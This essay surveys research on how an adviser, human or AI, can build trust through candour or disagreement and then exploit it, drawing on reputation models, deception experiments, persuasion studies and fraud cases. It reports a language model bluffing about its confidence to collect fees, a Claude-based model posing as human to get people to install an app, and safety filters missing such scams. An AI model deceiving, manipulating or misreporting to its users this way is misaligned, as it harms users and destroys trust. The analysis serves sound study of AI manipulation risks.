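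*When is Reputation Bad?* (Ely, Fudenberg and Levine, 2008) shows when this happens. Customers must be free to stay away, and anything a mechanic could do to attract them must also risk making him look bad. The problem remains even if later customers learn how the repairs turned out, as long as that information is imperfect. It goes away if customers think it likely enough that the mechanic always makes the right repair, whatever that does to his reputation.

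Ely and Välimäki also show that the loss can be avoided when all parties have long-run objectives. The finance director consults her adviser every day, so she has reason to accept a few suspicious-looking answers while she learns more about it. Someone who uses a chatbot once, after reading what other people thought of it, has less reason to accept such answers.

People do sometimes behave like the mechanic. *Doing Bad to Look Good*, by Soraperra, Suvorov and colleagues, reports an experiment in which some participants acted badly in the short run to earn more later, when a good image would be worth money in future interactions. Participants did not act badly merely because they cared how others saw them.

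### An experiment with one important round

The users in these models work out what a clever enemy would do. Ettinger and Jehiel tested whether real people do the same. One of their inspirations was a Second World War operation in which German counter-intelligence captured radio transmitters belonging to the Red Orchestra, a Soviet spy network. The Germans kept using them to send Moscow accurate and even important information, presumably so that Moscow would believe a false report at a decisive moment. The plan didn't quite work, because the network's leader managed to warn Moscow.

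Their experiment, mostly with students at a university in Paris, used the payoffs described earlier but ran for twenty rounds. In each round, the adviser, who knew whether the truth was 0 or 1, sent the user a message. The user chose a number and then learned whether the message had been true. The fifth round counted five times as much as any other. One adviser in five was a machine that always told the truth. The others were people who earned more the further the user's number was from the truth. They had to lie in about half the rounds but could choose which ones. Users knew all this except what the human advisers were paid for.

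In a little over a quarter of cases, the human adviser told the truth for four rounds and lied in the fifth. If everyone had reasoned perfectly, this would have happened only about 15% of the time, and waiting would have earned no more than lying earlier. Advisers who waited actually earned an average of 362 points over the first five rounds, compared with 297 for those who lied sooner.

The tactic worked because most users kept trusting the adviser. Of the users who had received four true messages, 59% grew more and more trusting through the fifth round. Only 24% grew more trusting for four rounds and then became cautious in the fifth. Over the first five rounds, the cautious users averaged 701 points and the trusting ones 627. A user who ignored every message and always answered ½ would have earned 675, so the trusting majority would have done better without an adviser.

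Ettinger and Jehiel explain this by supposing that about three-quarters of the participants reasoned coarsely, meaning that they knew how often people lied overall but did not consider when they would lie. A coarse user treats a human adviser as someone who tosses a coin before every message. Such an adviser would tell the truth four times in a row only once in sixteen attempts, so after four true messages she thinks there is an 80% chance that she has a machine:

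0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 1/16) = 0.8.

She therefore expects only a 10% chance of a lie in the fifth round. But if a quarter of the human advisers are deliberately waiting for that round to lie, the real probability is 50%, and she should ignore the message. She wrongly treats the adviser's record as a random sample of its behaviour, when the adviser chose what to put in it.

By the same reasoning, an adviser should wait before lying to a coarse user. Telling the truth in the first four rounds earns the adviser about 0.36 points on the model's scale, 0.75 less than the 1.11 it would have earned by lying in the first round and facing a suspicious user afterwards. In the fifth round, a lie earns a trusted adviser 4.05, which is 2.80 more than the 1.25 earned by an adviser already caught lying.

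The tactic was about as common when only one adviser in ten was a machine, and also when human advisers could lie as often as they liked. Doubling the weight of the fifth round did not make it more common (its frequency in those sessions was 19%), although it would have if everyone had reasoned perfectly.

In another version, Ettinger and Jehiel told users that the human advisers were paid to mislead them. This made little difference in the first two games, when advisers who waited earned an average of 386 points, but over the last three games their average fell to 285. Users who knew the motive needed some practice before they could defend themselves, and those who did not know it showed no comparable improvement over five games.

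When the game ended after the fifth round, only 5% of human advisers told the truth four times and then lied, which doesn't fit the explanation. Ettinger and Jehiel admit that they have no good explanation for this. This result is a reason not to expect the figure of about a quarter in other settings.

The users in this experiment had no opinions for an adviser to contradict, so the experiment did not test whether disagreement builds trust. It showed that a short run of true statements can make people believe a costly lie, even when they know that four out of five advisers are people who lie half the time. The finance director received a much longer run of true statements and no such warning.

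### Admitting doubt to win trust

The Confidence Game, the two-round game in which Arghal and colleagues tested a language model, also comes with a theory of when an adviser should admit that it will probably fail at a task.

The adviser has two hidden traits: whether it is honest or strategic, and whether its ability is high or low. In each round it gets either an easy task, which it will probably do well, or a hard one, which it will probably fail. An adviser with high ability gets easy tasks more often. The adviser then reports high or low confidence, and the user either pays a fee to delegate the task or does it herself, which always works but takes more effort. An honest adviser reports its confidence truthfully, while a strategic one tries to collect as many fees as it can.

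Honest reporting by every adviser can't be an equilibrium. If the user believed that all advisers reported truthfully, she would blame bad luck for any failure that followed a confident report. A strategic adviser could then claim high confidence on a hard task, collect the fee and keep its reputation for honesty even if it failed. It would therefore misreport, and the user's belief would be false.

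Reporting low confidence can earn trust for a similar reason. If strategic advisers always claim high confidence, only an honest one would report low confidence. When the adviser reports low confidence, the user does the first task herself, but she is then sure to delegate in the second round if the adviser reports high confidence. By not doing the first task, the adviser also avoids failing it in front of her.

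Whether a strategic adviser should make this sacrifice depends on how secure its reputation is. If the user would still trust it after a failure, it should claim high confidence on every hard task. If one failure would end her trust, it should always bluff only when the current fee is worth more to it than the next fee multiplied by the chance of failing. This is the same condition that makes a correction worthwhile, with the next fee as the prize. When the current fee is worth less than that, the adviser bluffs on some hard tasks and admits its doubts on others. It bluffs more often as the user's trust grows, because she becomes more willing to blame a failure on bad luck.

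An adviser might also pretend to doubt itself when it is likely to succeed. This false modesty benefits the adviser only if the user takes low confidence to be at least as good a sign as high confidence. Honest advisers make that difficult, because they report high confidence on every easy task. Let h be the probability the user assigns to the adviser being honest. To offset the honest reports, strategic advisers must claim high confidence more often on hard tasks than on easy ones, and the difference between the two rates must be at least h / (1 − h). The difference can't exceed 1, so false modesty can benefit the adviser only if h is at most one half, whatever the fee or the value of the task. Even then, strategic advisers must also bluff on some of the hard tasks.

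Bils and colleagues study a different reason for feigning ignorance. In their model, a spy who is a known adversary may have secret information, and waits to use it so that the target will act more openly. The target has to believe that the spy is uninformed, but doesn't have to believe that the spy is honest.

### What a language model did in the game

Arghal and colleagues had a language model play the adviser in 100 conditions, which varied the user's beliefs about the model's honesty and ability, and how much the current fee counted. On average across these conditions, the model bluffed on 56% of hard tasks. It reported high confidence on 98.3% of the tasks it would probably complete, so it showed almost no false modesty.

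In cases where an ideal strategist would always bluff, the model bluffed 72% of the time. The researchers also asked it what it expected to earn from each report, and its choices matched its estimates 95% of the time. But it underestimated how much the user trusted it. On average, it put the chance that she would delegate after a confident report at 68%, when she was certain to. It also expected to receive less than half of its next fee in cases where that fee was guaranteed. A model that understood its users better would therefore have bluffed more in this game.

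Another test used real multiple-choice mathematics questions and left the model to estimate its own chance of being right. Outside the game, its average confidence was about 10 percentage points higher than its accuracy. The game's incentives widened the gap to about 19 points and made its reported confidence less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. When the model reported at least 90% confidence, it was right 87% of the time outside the game but only 74% inside it.

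Arghal and colleagues calculated that a user who took the model's reports from the first test at face value would lose 68% of what she could have gained by delegating to an honest adviser. A wary user who knew exactly how often the model bluffed would still suffer 71% of that loss, because she could discount confident reports but couldn't tell which ones were bluffs. When users were more trusting, an even larger share of the loss was unavoidable.

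Greater ability among advisers reduced the harm but did not eliminate it. If every adviser were strategic and none had high ability, a user who believed the reports would lose more than five times the gain an honest adviser could have brought her. If all of them had high ability, she would still lose 36% of that gain. If fewer than 64% had high ability, she would do better with no adviser.

The model did take its reputation into account, bluffing 12 to 16 percentage points less often when the current fee fell below the level at which, in theory, an adviser with a fragile reputation should start to hold back. But it made the same reduction when its reputation was secure and holding back gained it nothing, and in most cases it still bluffed on about half or more of the hard tasks. An AI adviser that behaved this way with the finance director would probably have oversold itself long before the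 ninth month, giving her a chance to notice.

The game also gave the model far less reason to be patient than an adviser hoping to direct a company's cash reserve would have. Once the model had earned the user's trust, it could only collect another fee, and the user could lose at most the value of a single task.

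## Persuasion experiments: arguing against one's own interest and admitting flaws

In economists' models, an objection convinces people most when they expected the adviser to agree. Psychologists have tested versions of this idea since the 1960s, with criminals, politicians, advertisers and company executives as the advisers. Most of their experiments measure how a single message changes opinions on the subject it addresses. They are therefore better evidence that disagreement can raise an adviser's credibility than that the adviser can use that credibility to persuade people on other subjects.

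### Speakers who argue against themselves

In 1966, Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams gave students a statement, supposedly from either a criminal or a prosecutor, that called for either stronger or weaker law enforcement. The criminal had little influence when he argued for weaker enforcement, which presumably would have benefited him. Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion* reports that he was very persuasive when he argued for stronger enforcement. His knowledge of the law was the same in both cases, but he had no selfish reason to argue for stronger enforcement.

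Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken (1978) explained such results by listeners' beliefs about why a speaker takes a position. Listeners may suspect knowledge bias, meaning that his background has shown him only one side of the question, or reporting bias, meaning that he is telling his audience what it wants to hear. In their experiment, participants read a speech by a politician who opposed a polluting company. He persuaded them more when they believed he had given it to the company's supporters than to people who already agreed with him. Lumen Learning's psychology textbook similarly contrasts paid witnesses, whom people discount, with speakers who address someone known to disagree.

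When the finance director's adviser contradicts her about a lease, she has a reason to stop suspecting it of reporting bias. She has no such reason to rule out knowledge bias, because a model that learned accounting from out-of-date textbooks would be just as sincere when it wrongly contradicted her.

The participants who read the politician's speech were also onlookers, since he was contradicting somebody else. People admire a speaker's courage more easily when the mistake is not their own. The finance director hears that the mistake is hers, so her irritation might offset some of the credit an onlooker would give.

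### Newspapers that surprise their readers

*Media Bias and Influence* (Chiang and Knight, 2009) studied persuasion outside the laboratory by combining daily surveys from the 2000 and 2004 American presidential campaigns with the dates on which newspapers endorsed a candidate. Of the 32,014 people in the sample, about 12% answered after their newspaper's endorsement had appeared. People tend to choose newspapers that share their politics, so comparing a paper's readers before and after its endorsement helps separate the endorsement's influence from opinions they already held.

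Their model resembles the one in which a minister learns most from an enthusiast's objection. A newspaper sees a noisy signal of which candidate is better, and endorses the Democrat if the signal passes a threshold. A left-leaning paper has a low threshold and a right-leaning paper a high one. If P is the probability that the paper endorses the Democrat, its endorsement tells readers that the signal was, on average,

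φ(z) / P

standard deviations above neutral, where z is the threshold and φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at that point.

Chiang and Knight estimated P, a newspaper's chance of endorsing the Democrat, from its ownership and its readers' preferences before the endorsement. The *New York Times* had a 90% chance of endorsing Al Gore in 2000, so its endorsement implied an average signal of only 0.20. At the *Washington Post*, with a 54% chance, an endorsement of Gore implied 0.74. The *Dallas Morning News*, with a 17% chance, endorsed George W. Bush. If it had endorsed Gore, the implied signal would have been 1.49, more than seven times that of the *New York Times*.

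Voters behaved roughly as the model predicts. The expected endorsements in New York and Dallas persuaded less than 1% of readers to switch to the endorsed candidate. Among the twenty largest papers, the most surprising endorsements, in the *Denver Post* and the *Chicago Sun-Times*, persuaded about 3%. Chiang and Knight estimated these percentages from one relationship fitted to all the newspapers rather than measuring each paper separately. When they ignored how surprising the endorsements were, the average effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

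The result is less secure than it first appears. Allowing opinion to follow a separate trend among each newspaper's readers left the effect statistically significant only at the looser 10% level. In another check, the effect was larger but too uncertain to be significant. However, it was much stronger among moderate voters, who had more room to change their minds. The published 2011 version keeps the main conclusion that an endorsement's influence depends on its credibility.

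These readers gave extra weight to a particular endorsement because they knew the paper's usual leaning. Both the *Denver Post* and the *Chicago Sun-Times* switched parties in 2004. The study did not follow individual readers from one election to the next, so it could not test whether readers surprised by a paper's endorsement in 2000 found its next one easier to believe.

### Admitting that the other side has a point

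A speaker can also argue partly against their own position by mentioning the case for the other side. Psychologists call this a two-sided message. It is refutational if the speaker answers the opposing argument and nonrefutational if the speaker only mentions it.

Daniel O'Keefe's 1999 meta-analysis pooled 107 studies with 20,111 participants. PsyBlog's *Balanced Arguments Are More Persuasive* summarises it as finding that two-sided messages are more persuasive, with a proviso about how the speaker presents the opposing view. In O'Keefe's analysis, how two-sided messages compared with one-sided ones depended on whether the speaker refuted the other side and whether the message was an advertisement.

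| Kind of message | Treatment of the other side | Credibility | Persuasiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not advertising | Refutes it | Higher | Higher |
| Not advertising | Only mentions it | No clear difference | Lower |
| Advertising | Refutes it | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Advertising | Only mentions it | Higher | No clear difference |

Few studies had tested advertisements that refute the other side, so the third row is weak evidence.

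Suppose the finance director's adviser admits that the investment vehicle will lock up her money for a year. That admission alone gives her a reason to say no. But if the adviser adds that the company's credit line would cover any shortfall, it answers the objection and shows that it thought about her position. The adviser also chooses which objections to mention, so it can raise the lock-up and leave out the investment's poor prospects, which it has no answer for.

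Advertisers who only mention a weakness seem to become more credible but not more persuasive. Martin Eisend's 2006 meta-analysis of two-sided advertising found that admitting weaknesses tends to make advertisements more credible, but some experiments have found that it makes people less willing to buy. An advertisement that admits a car is slow may convince buyers that the manufacturer is honest, but it may also put them off by convincing them that the car is slow.

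Strategic disagreement could avoid this trade-off. The car manufacturer has to admit a flaw in the product it is selling, whereas the finance director's adviser can show candour about an invoice without making the investment it sells her less attractive.

Choices about how to present a message usually have small effects on how persuasive it is. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 such choices, including whether to present one side or both and whether to tell a story or make a plain argument. The typical effect was a correlation of about 0.10. At that size, if half of all listeners were persuaded overall and equal numbers heard each version, the better version would persuade 55% of its listeners and the worse version 45%.

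If one language model advised ten thousand finance directors, the better version would persuade 1,000 more of them than the worse one. But O'Keefe and Hoeken also argue that persuaders can't count on such effects, even when researchers specify when they should appear. Admissions of weakness that worked in one experiment could have no effect when added to an AI adviser, or could make it less persuasive.

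### The broken chocolate bar

Admitting a flaw can also help for reasons unrelated to honesty. *When Blemishing Leads to Blossoming* (Ein-Gar, Shiv and Tormala, 2012) tested descriptions of products with and without a minor defect. The products were hiking boots that came in only two colours (141 participants), a chocolate bar with a break in it (235 students, who could buy it) and champagne glasses that lacked a hard box (83 participants). In all three studies, the minor defect could make the product more appealing.

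| Product and measure | Low effort: praise only | Low effort: praise and a flaw | High effort: praise only | High effort: praise and a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boots: interest in buying (1–7) | 3.29 | 4.26 | 4.24 | 3.36 |
| Chocolate: bars bought per student | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| Glasses: willingness to try (1–5) | 2.74 | 3.83 | 3.94 | 2.83 |

"Low effort" means that people gave the description little thought. In the boots study, the researchers distracted participants by asking them to count how often they looked away from the screen. They approached some of the chocolate buyers just before an exam. In the glasses study, they used a questionnaire to separate people who think in broad impressions from those who attend to details. A flaw made the product more attractive to the less careful group and less attractive to the more careful one.

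The order also mattered when participants were distracted. In a fourth study, 136 people saw boots beside a slightly damaged box and rated the boots on a scale from −3 to +3. Distracted participants rated them 2.17 if they read the praise before seeing the box and 1.45 if they saw the box first. Careful participants gave almost the same rating either way (1.87 and 1.88).

Ein-Gar and colleagues believe that a weak criticism makes distracted people return to their first impression but doesn't change it, so the good points look better. To check whether the flaw had instead made the seller look honest, they ran a further study with 75 distracted participants. Ratings of the seller's honesty, credibility and trustworthiness did not differ between versions. With about 25 people seeing each version, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference, but it does not support the idea that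 candour explains the effect.

These studies may exaggerate the effect of admitting a flaw. The table contains six comparisons between a description with a flaw and one without. Their t values (each difference divided by its standard error) all fall between 1.92 and 2.25, close to the usual cut-off for statistical significance, about 2. Even if the effect is real, chance would normally scatter six such values much more widely. Selective reporting of successful analyses can produce a cluster like this one.

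In *Positively useless*, Shoham, Moldovan and Steinhart found a related effect in online reviews. Adding an irrelevant review to a set of favourable ones made people prefer the product more, but only if the irrelevant review was labelled negative, for example with one star. They attribute this to buyers feeling more confident that their information is complete. This is closer to the effect that strategic disagreement relies on, because a user who has seen some criticism may stop looking for more.

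An adviser might even gain from its own mistakes. Aronson (1966), in *The effect of a pratfall on increasing interpersonal attractiveness*, found that a clumsy blunder made a superior person more attractive and a mediocre person less so. He conjectured that the blunder made the superior person seem more human. An AI adviser with a nearly perfect record might likewise seem more approachable if it apologised for a typing error. A wrong figure in the accounts would be riskier because, unlike a clumsy accident, it is evidence about the ability that a finance director is relying on.

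None of these effects requires the adviser to contradict anyone. They suggest that mentioning a trivial drawback could make a distracted user more favourable to a recommendation. The experiments with boots, chocolate and glasses all suggest that it would make a careful user less favourable. A finance director deciding where to put most of her firm's reserve would presumably be careful.

### Winning favour by disagreeing

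Psychologists who study ingratiation, or winning someone's favour to get something from them, noticed long ago that constant agreement reveals the ulterior motive. An employee who praises every idea his boss has will eventually seem to want a promotion. He may do better to disagree about a few safe things.

In an early experiment, published in 1963, Edward Jones, Kenneth Gergen and Robert Jones had junior and senior naval officer trainees exchange written opinions, and told some of them that it was important to get on with their partners. Among those told this, the juniors conformed more than the seniors, and the gap widened as the topic came closer to naval matters, on which the seniors' rank depended. The juniors had less need to agree on topics that didn't matter to the Navy, so a trainee could disagree with his superior about films, for example, while supporting him on seamanship.

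The experiment recorded how people try to win favour but did not measure how well they succeed. It also suggests another use for strategic disagreement, which is to make flattery sound sincere. The adviser could correct the finance director on small points and then praise a plan of her own. If the disastrous investment were her idea, that praise would do as much harm as a recommendation.

Whether people defy expectations can depend on their status and the task. Gergen and Taylor (1969), in *Social Expectancy And Self-Presentation In A Status Hierarchy*, told participants what a supposed partner expected of them. High-status participants avoided presenting themselves as expected when the task stressed productivity. Participants mostly conformed when the task stressed solidarity or when they had low status. An AI system that a company installs as an accounting expert is somewhat like the high-status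 participants on the productivity task. A companion chatbot is closer to those who conformed, and its users might be less willing to tolerate contradiction.

The timing of criticism may matter as much as its subject. Finkel and Baumeister (2010), in *Attraction and Rejection*, write that early attraction researchers asked whether people prefer someone who grows to like them over someone who liked them from the beginning. Elliot Aronson and Darwyn Linder tested this in 1965 by having participants overhear another person evaluate them several times. Participants liked the evaluator best when the judgments began negative and became favourable, even more than when they were favourable throughout.

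One possible reason is that early criticism shows the evaluator does not praise everybody. Users might therefore trust an AI adviser's later approval more if it had criticized their first few reports than if it had approved from the start. But Aronson and Linder measured liking, and the criticism was of the participants themselves. People can like an evaluator for coming to approve of them without being more willing to take its investment advice.

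The clearest description of the tactic in the workplace comes from research on company boards. *Stealthy Footsteps to the Boardroom* (Stern and Westphal, 2010) drew on interviews with 42 directors of large American firms to identify ways of gaining influence that the target is less likely to see as manipulative. Management-Issues' *Flattery will get you everywhere* lists seven such methods that help executives win board seats. One is "arguing prior to conforming", in which the executive disputes the boss's opinion for a while before accepting it. Another is to disguise flattery as a request for advice, by asking the boss how he closed a deal so successfully.

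The boss is then pleased to think that his colleague has a mind of his own and that the boss's argument was good enough to win him over. Mays reports in *Corporate Sweet Talk* that flattery led to board appointments only if the target didn't recognise that the flatterer wanted a favour. Arguing first helps to hide that motive. But this finding is about successful flattery in general, so it doesn't show how much the arguing contributes.

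Real opposition seems to have the reverse effect. Kellogg Insight (2008) describes an earlier survey by the same two researchers. Directors were 64% more likely to be appointed to another board on which their chief executive sat if, over a year, they challenged his strategic opinions one time fewer, paid him two more compliments and did him one personal favour. The figure combines all three changes, so it does not isolate the effect of disagreement. A survey also cannot rule out that chief executives quarrel less with people they already like and are more likely to recommend them.

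The two findings are consistent if arguing before conforming works mainly because the person conforms in the end. That limits how far an AI adviser could use the tactic. Suppose the finance director assigns a lease to 2026, the adviser objects, she explains, and it says it is convinced. She may well think it open-minded, but she will also have learned that it was wrong about leases, which in the earlier calculations cut her belief in its competence from 50% to 25%. Losing an argument does little harm to an executive who wants a board seat, because he needs the boss to like him, but an adviser that wants to direct the cash reserve needs the director to think it knows better than she does.

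### When nobody knows what the speaker wants

The students who heard the criminal knew what criminals want, and newspaper readers could guess their paper's politics, so both groups could tell which statements were surprising. Users of an AI system may not know what to expect it to say, and the formula for newspaper endorsements shows how much such expectations matter.

Suppose a user thinks her adviser approves of four plans in five. If we treat its verdict like an endorsement, an objection implies an average signal 1.40 standard deviations against her plan, while approval implies only 0.35 in its favour. If she instead thinks the adviser is neutral, and so equally likely to approve or object, either verdict implies an average signal of 0.80 standard deviations. An objection then carries less weight, but the adviser doesn't need to object to prove its good faith. She already gives its approval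 more than twice the weight she would give approval from an adviser she expects to flatter her.

Advertisers will pay for that appearance of neutrality. Macmillan's social psychology textbook describes agencies that hire writers to pose online as delighted customers, even making deliberate typing errors, so that readers will think they have no stake in the sale. A chatbot may look disinterested without that effort, since it earns no visible commission and has no career. If so, contradicting users would add less to its credibility than arguing against self-interest added to the criminal's.

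Techniques that depend only on the wording of a message should transfer to AI more easily. A language model can raise an objection and answer it, or put a trivial drawback after a list of advantages, as well as any copywriter can. In *Persuasive Natural Language Generation*, Duerr and Gloor (2021) reviewed 77 articles to catalogue devices a persuasive text generator might use. One of their five categories was trustworthiness. They based the categories on business advice that recommends confidence and flattery.

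Knowing a speaker's interest also limits how much trust he can gain by saying something surprising. Someone who believed the criminal about law enforcement could doubt him again if he asked for a shorter sentence. A regular reader of the *Denver Post* could take its endorsement of Gore seriously and still discount its next predictable editorial. The finance director can't tell which of her adviser's statements serve its interest, because she doesn't know that it has an interest in the reserve.

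## Case reports from fraud and selling

Most persuasion experiments stop after one message, but a swindler continues until he gets the money. Accounts of fraud and selling therefore show how people use trust as well as how they gain it. Swindlers and salespeople usually gain it through small benefits or friendly attention, and seldom by telling the other person she is wrong.

### Letting the victim win

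American confidence men used to let a victim make a real profit before they robbed him. They called this profit "the convincer", and *The Big Con* (Maurer, 1940) lists it as the fifth of ten steps in their most ambitious swindles. Maurer, a linguist, learned about the swindles while studying criminals' slang.

The con men begin by finding a well-to-do victim and winning his confidence. A partner then shows him a dishonest way to make money that supposedly cannot fail, such as betting on a horse race that has already finished. He tries it and makes a substantial profit. The con men work out how much more he could invest, send him home to fetch the money, and take it from him in a fake gambling club or broker's office. Finally, they get rid of him quietly and make sure the police do nothing.

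The victim can count his winnings, so he is right that the scheme paid him. But the con men decide when it pays, so he can learn little from a small bet about what they will do with a large one. The finance director drew a similar conclusion from her invoices, but her adviser gave her unwelcome news, while the con men give their victim what he hopes for.

A convincer need not cost the swindler any money. Around 1900, Buck Boatwright ran a swindle based on fixed prizefights. His accomplice would slip the victim several hundred dollars for a first bet, which made the victim more willing to fetch his own money. Boatwright's men held all the stakes, so they got the loan straight back.

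Maurer got his facts from con men, who may have boasted. He also changed some details and attributed some episodes to the wrong people to protect his informants. Con men and police agreed that about 90% of victims never complained, partly because a victim would have to admit that he had meant to cheat somebody too. Marks who took their winnings and went home would rarely appear in the stories con men liked to tell. The book is therefore good evidence of the order of the steps in a con, but not of how often cons succeeded.

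Later writers describe the same order. Healy (2002), in *Cooling the Mark Out*, quotes a summary of a 1952 paper by the sociologist Erving Goffman in which the victim wins a little in a rigged game and then invests more. CrimeReads' *The Evolution and Art of the Big Con* also describes this order, but it uses Maurer's slang and may be following his account.

### Withdrawals that build confidence

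The modern equivalent is an online fraud called romance baiting or "pig butchering". A stranger befriends the victim over weeks or months and then steers her to a fake cryptocurrency platform, which shows her large, fictitious gains. The scammer may let her withdraw a small amount before urging her to invest more, according to FinCEN (2023), the US Treasury's financial crimes unit. When she tries to withdraw the rest, the scammer demands taxes or fees and eventually disappears.

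FinCEN tells banks to look for customers who receive back about as much cryptocurrency as they sent, or slightly more, and then send much larger amounts. Another warning sign is a customer who makes several small transfers and suddenly switches to large ones, because some victims test a platform before committing more money. Testing is sensible, but it exposes only scammers who steal the small transfers instead of waiting for larger ones.

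In *How Do Crypto Flows Finance Slavery?*, Griffin and Mei looked for these payments by tracing money from addresses that victims had reported, using the public transaction records of Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network. Between 2021 and 2023, the scam networks sent an average of 98,682 payments a year of less than $10,000 each to accounts at cryptocurrency exchanges, most commonly in round amounts such as $100, $200 or $500. Griffin and Mei infer from this pattern that many were payments to victims. The records don't show what scammers told the recipients or whether the payments led them to invest more, so they aren't enough to measure how well the tactic works.

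A scammer's payment to a victim would not have to work very well to be profitable. Like an adviser's correction, it only has to raise the chance of winning the prize by enough to make up for what is given up. Griffin and Mei cite a survey in which the median American victim lost $100,000. With that much to gain, a $500 payment would be worth making if it raised the chance of success by more than half a percentage point. They also cite official American figures for romance scams of all kinds, where the median reported loss was $4,400. The payment would then have to raise the chance by about 11 points. These thresholds are too high when the scammer is returning some of the victim's own deposit, because the payment then costs the scammer less than $500.

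The scale of the fraud suggests that the overall method works often enough. FinCEN later counted 33,904 reports from financial institutions between September 2023 and the end of 2025, covering about $12.7 billion in suspected scam activity. But the fraud also relies on affection, loneliness and pressure to act quickly, and nobody has separated the effects of these from the effect of the withdrawal. Victims who report may also be unusual, since a study that Griffin and Mei cite found that only about 3% of consumer-fraud victims go to a government agency.

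Romance scams rely little on contradicting the victim. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed five victims and 145 people who had worked in scam operations. The playbooks they collected recommend flattery, mirroring the victim's interests, displays of wealth and talk of a shared future. The tactic closest to opposition is fussing over the victim's health, for example by telling her to stop texting and eat. This gets her used to obeying but doesn't correct anything she believes.

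One victim refused for a long time to invest because it seemed risky. The scammer gained trust by agreeing with this objection. The scammer praised the victim's caution, apologised for any discomfort and suggested that the victim help manage the scammer's own account instead.

### A language model as a romance scammer

Gressel and colleagues also ran the week-long experiment in which 46% of participants installed an app at a language model's request and 18% did so at a person's. Each of the 22 participants texted two partners, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. They believed both were human, but one was a program built mainly on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with OpenAI's GPT-4o in support. The program sent short, informal messages with delays and typing errors, and had instructions to deny being an AI.

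Both partners followed a plan that the researchers had adapted from scam playbooks but kept platonic. The model began with small talk, pretended to be ill on the fourth day to gain sympathy, and mentioned on the fifth that it was helping a friend with an app. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app.

Participants then filled in questionnaires about both partners. They trusted the model more overall (p = 0.007), with clear differences in emotional trust (p = 0.004) and feelings of connection (p = 0.020). A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real difference. The model's advantage was less certain on reliableness, such as keeping promises (p = 0.076), which presumably matters more than connection to a finance director choosing an investment adviser. It was also less certain on a scale of trust in online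 conversations (p = 0.085).

About ten people installed the model's app, and about four installed the human's. A standard test for paired answers gives a p-value of about 0.03 if all four also installed the model's app, but about 0.18 if none of them did, in which case chance could easily explain the difference. The apps also differed in kind. The human recommended a puzzle and the model recommended a productivity tool, which some participants may have found more useful.

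The human partners may have been easy to beat. They were university staff with six hours of training, who chatted as part of their regular work and had far less experience than professional scammers. No one in the study risked money. Another ten people left before the end, and the researchers had asked those who stayed to keep talking, so the study could not test whether the model would have held a stranger's attention.

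Still, the study is good evidence that a model can gain enough trust to get people to act without disagreeing with them. One participant praised the model as a very good listener. When it forgot a participant's name or introduced itself twice, an apology was enough. No partner in the study made a point of disagreeing, so the study cannot show whether corrections would have worked better or worse than sympathy.

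Standard safety filters also missed the scam. Gressel and colleagues generated 250 romance-baiting conversations and ran them through three filters that check messages one at a time. The filters flagged some conversations, but only because they misclassified harmless remarks as something like harassment. Corrections to a company's accounts would contain even less for such filters to flag.

### The waiter who recommended cheaper dishes

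In *Influence*, the psychologist Robert Cialdini describes a waiter called Vincent who contradicted his customers when he served parties of eight to twelve. Whatever the first person ordered, Vincent frowned, glanced around for the manager and confided that the dish was not as good as usual that night. He then recommended two others that cost slightly less. After taking everyone's food order, he offered to choose the wine, and the party generally agreed. Later he recommended desserts too.

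Suppose the cheaper dish takes $4 off the bill and the party then orders a $60 bottle of wine it would otherwise have skipped. With a 15% tip, Vincent loses 60 cents on the dish and gains $9 on the wine. He also impresses the whole table while asking only one person to change her order.

The finance director could check the ledger, but Vincent's customer never tastes the dish she gave up, so she cannot discover that he says the same thing about every dish. Although she can't check his objection to her choice, it doesn't make him look incompetent, because a diner has no firm opinion about the kitchen that night and assumes that a waiter would know. By watching for the manager, Vincent also fakes a costly signal, suggesting that his honesty could get him into trouble.

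Vincent's customers may have ordered wine to repay a favour rather than because they trusted his judgment. In *The Business of Influence*, Rhoads and Cialdini describe a 1971 experiment in which a man gave some participants a bottle of cola and later sold them raffle tickets. Participants who received a cola bought more tickets than those who received nothing, and the recipients who disliked him bought as many as those who liked him. If Vincent's customers ordered out of gratitude, his method would work for a small purchase at the same meal but might not persuade anyone to risk a cash reserve months later.

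Cialdini watched Vincent's tables night after night, but he didn't have another waiter serve similar parties without the warning. Rhoads and Cialdini defend this kind of observation by arguing that sellers depend on results, so they keep methods that work and either drop those that fail or go out of business. That is a reason to take common sales methods seriously, but a charming waiter could keep a useless habit because his charm sells enough wine anyway. Also, waiters who tried the warning and only annoyed their customers would not have ended up in the book.

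### Sellers who give up part of a sale

Researchers have better evidence on sellers who make small sacrifices without contradicting the customer. UT Austin News' *Sellers Who Disclose True Value Can Maximize Profits* (2020) describes a study of 400 negotiations at an American chain of car dealerships. In 30 of them, the salesperson revealed early what the dealer had paid for the car. Those customers spent about $1,400 more on extras such as service plans than customers whose salesperson revealed it later or never.

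Buyers can look up a car's invoice price, but the extras are harder to research. The salespeople were therefore frank about what customers could easily check and made their profit on what was harder to check, much as the finance director's adviser did. The salespeople chose whether to disclose the price, so the more skilful ones may have disclosed it more often. But the researchers also found the same effect in simulated laboratory negotiations.

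Some sellers send customers to a competitor. Blanchard, Hada and Carlson (2018), in *When Referring Customers to Competitors Makes Business Sense*, found that 71% of 141 salespeople did this for secondary products. For example, an art gallery might tell someone buying an etching that another shop sells cheaper frames. In a field study at a fundraising table, a similar referral raised the odds of a donation by about 70%, which would raise a 30% donation rate to 42%.

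The referral worked only if the seller also explained why the other shop was cheaper, for instance because it was a gallery that specialised in art. If customers were just rewarding the seller for giving up a sale, a referral without the explanation should have helped too. Blanchard and colleagues think the comparison reassures customers that they are not overpaying for the main product. Appearing honest may therefore help the seller less than it seems to.

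Vincent is the only one of these sellers and swindlers whose method depends on telling people they have chosen badly.

| Case | What the person gets first | What the other side gets later | Type of approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big con | A real profit | All the money he can raise | Generosity |
| Romance baiting | Affection and a small withdrawal | Savings and borrowed money | Rapport and generosity |
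| Language-model experiment | A week of attention | An app installation | Rapport |
| Car dealership | The dealer's cost | Sales of extras | Disclosure |
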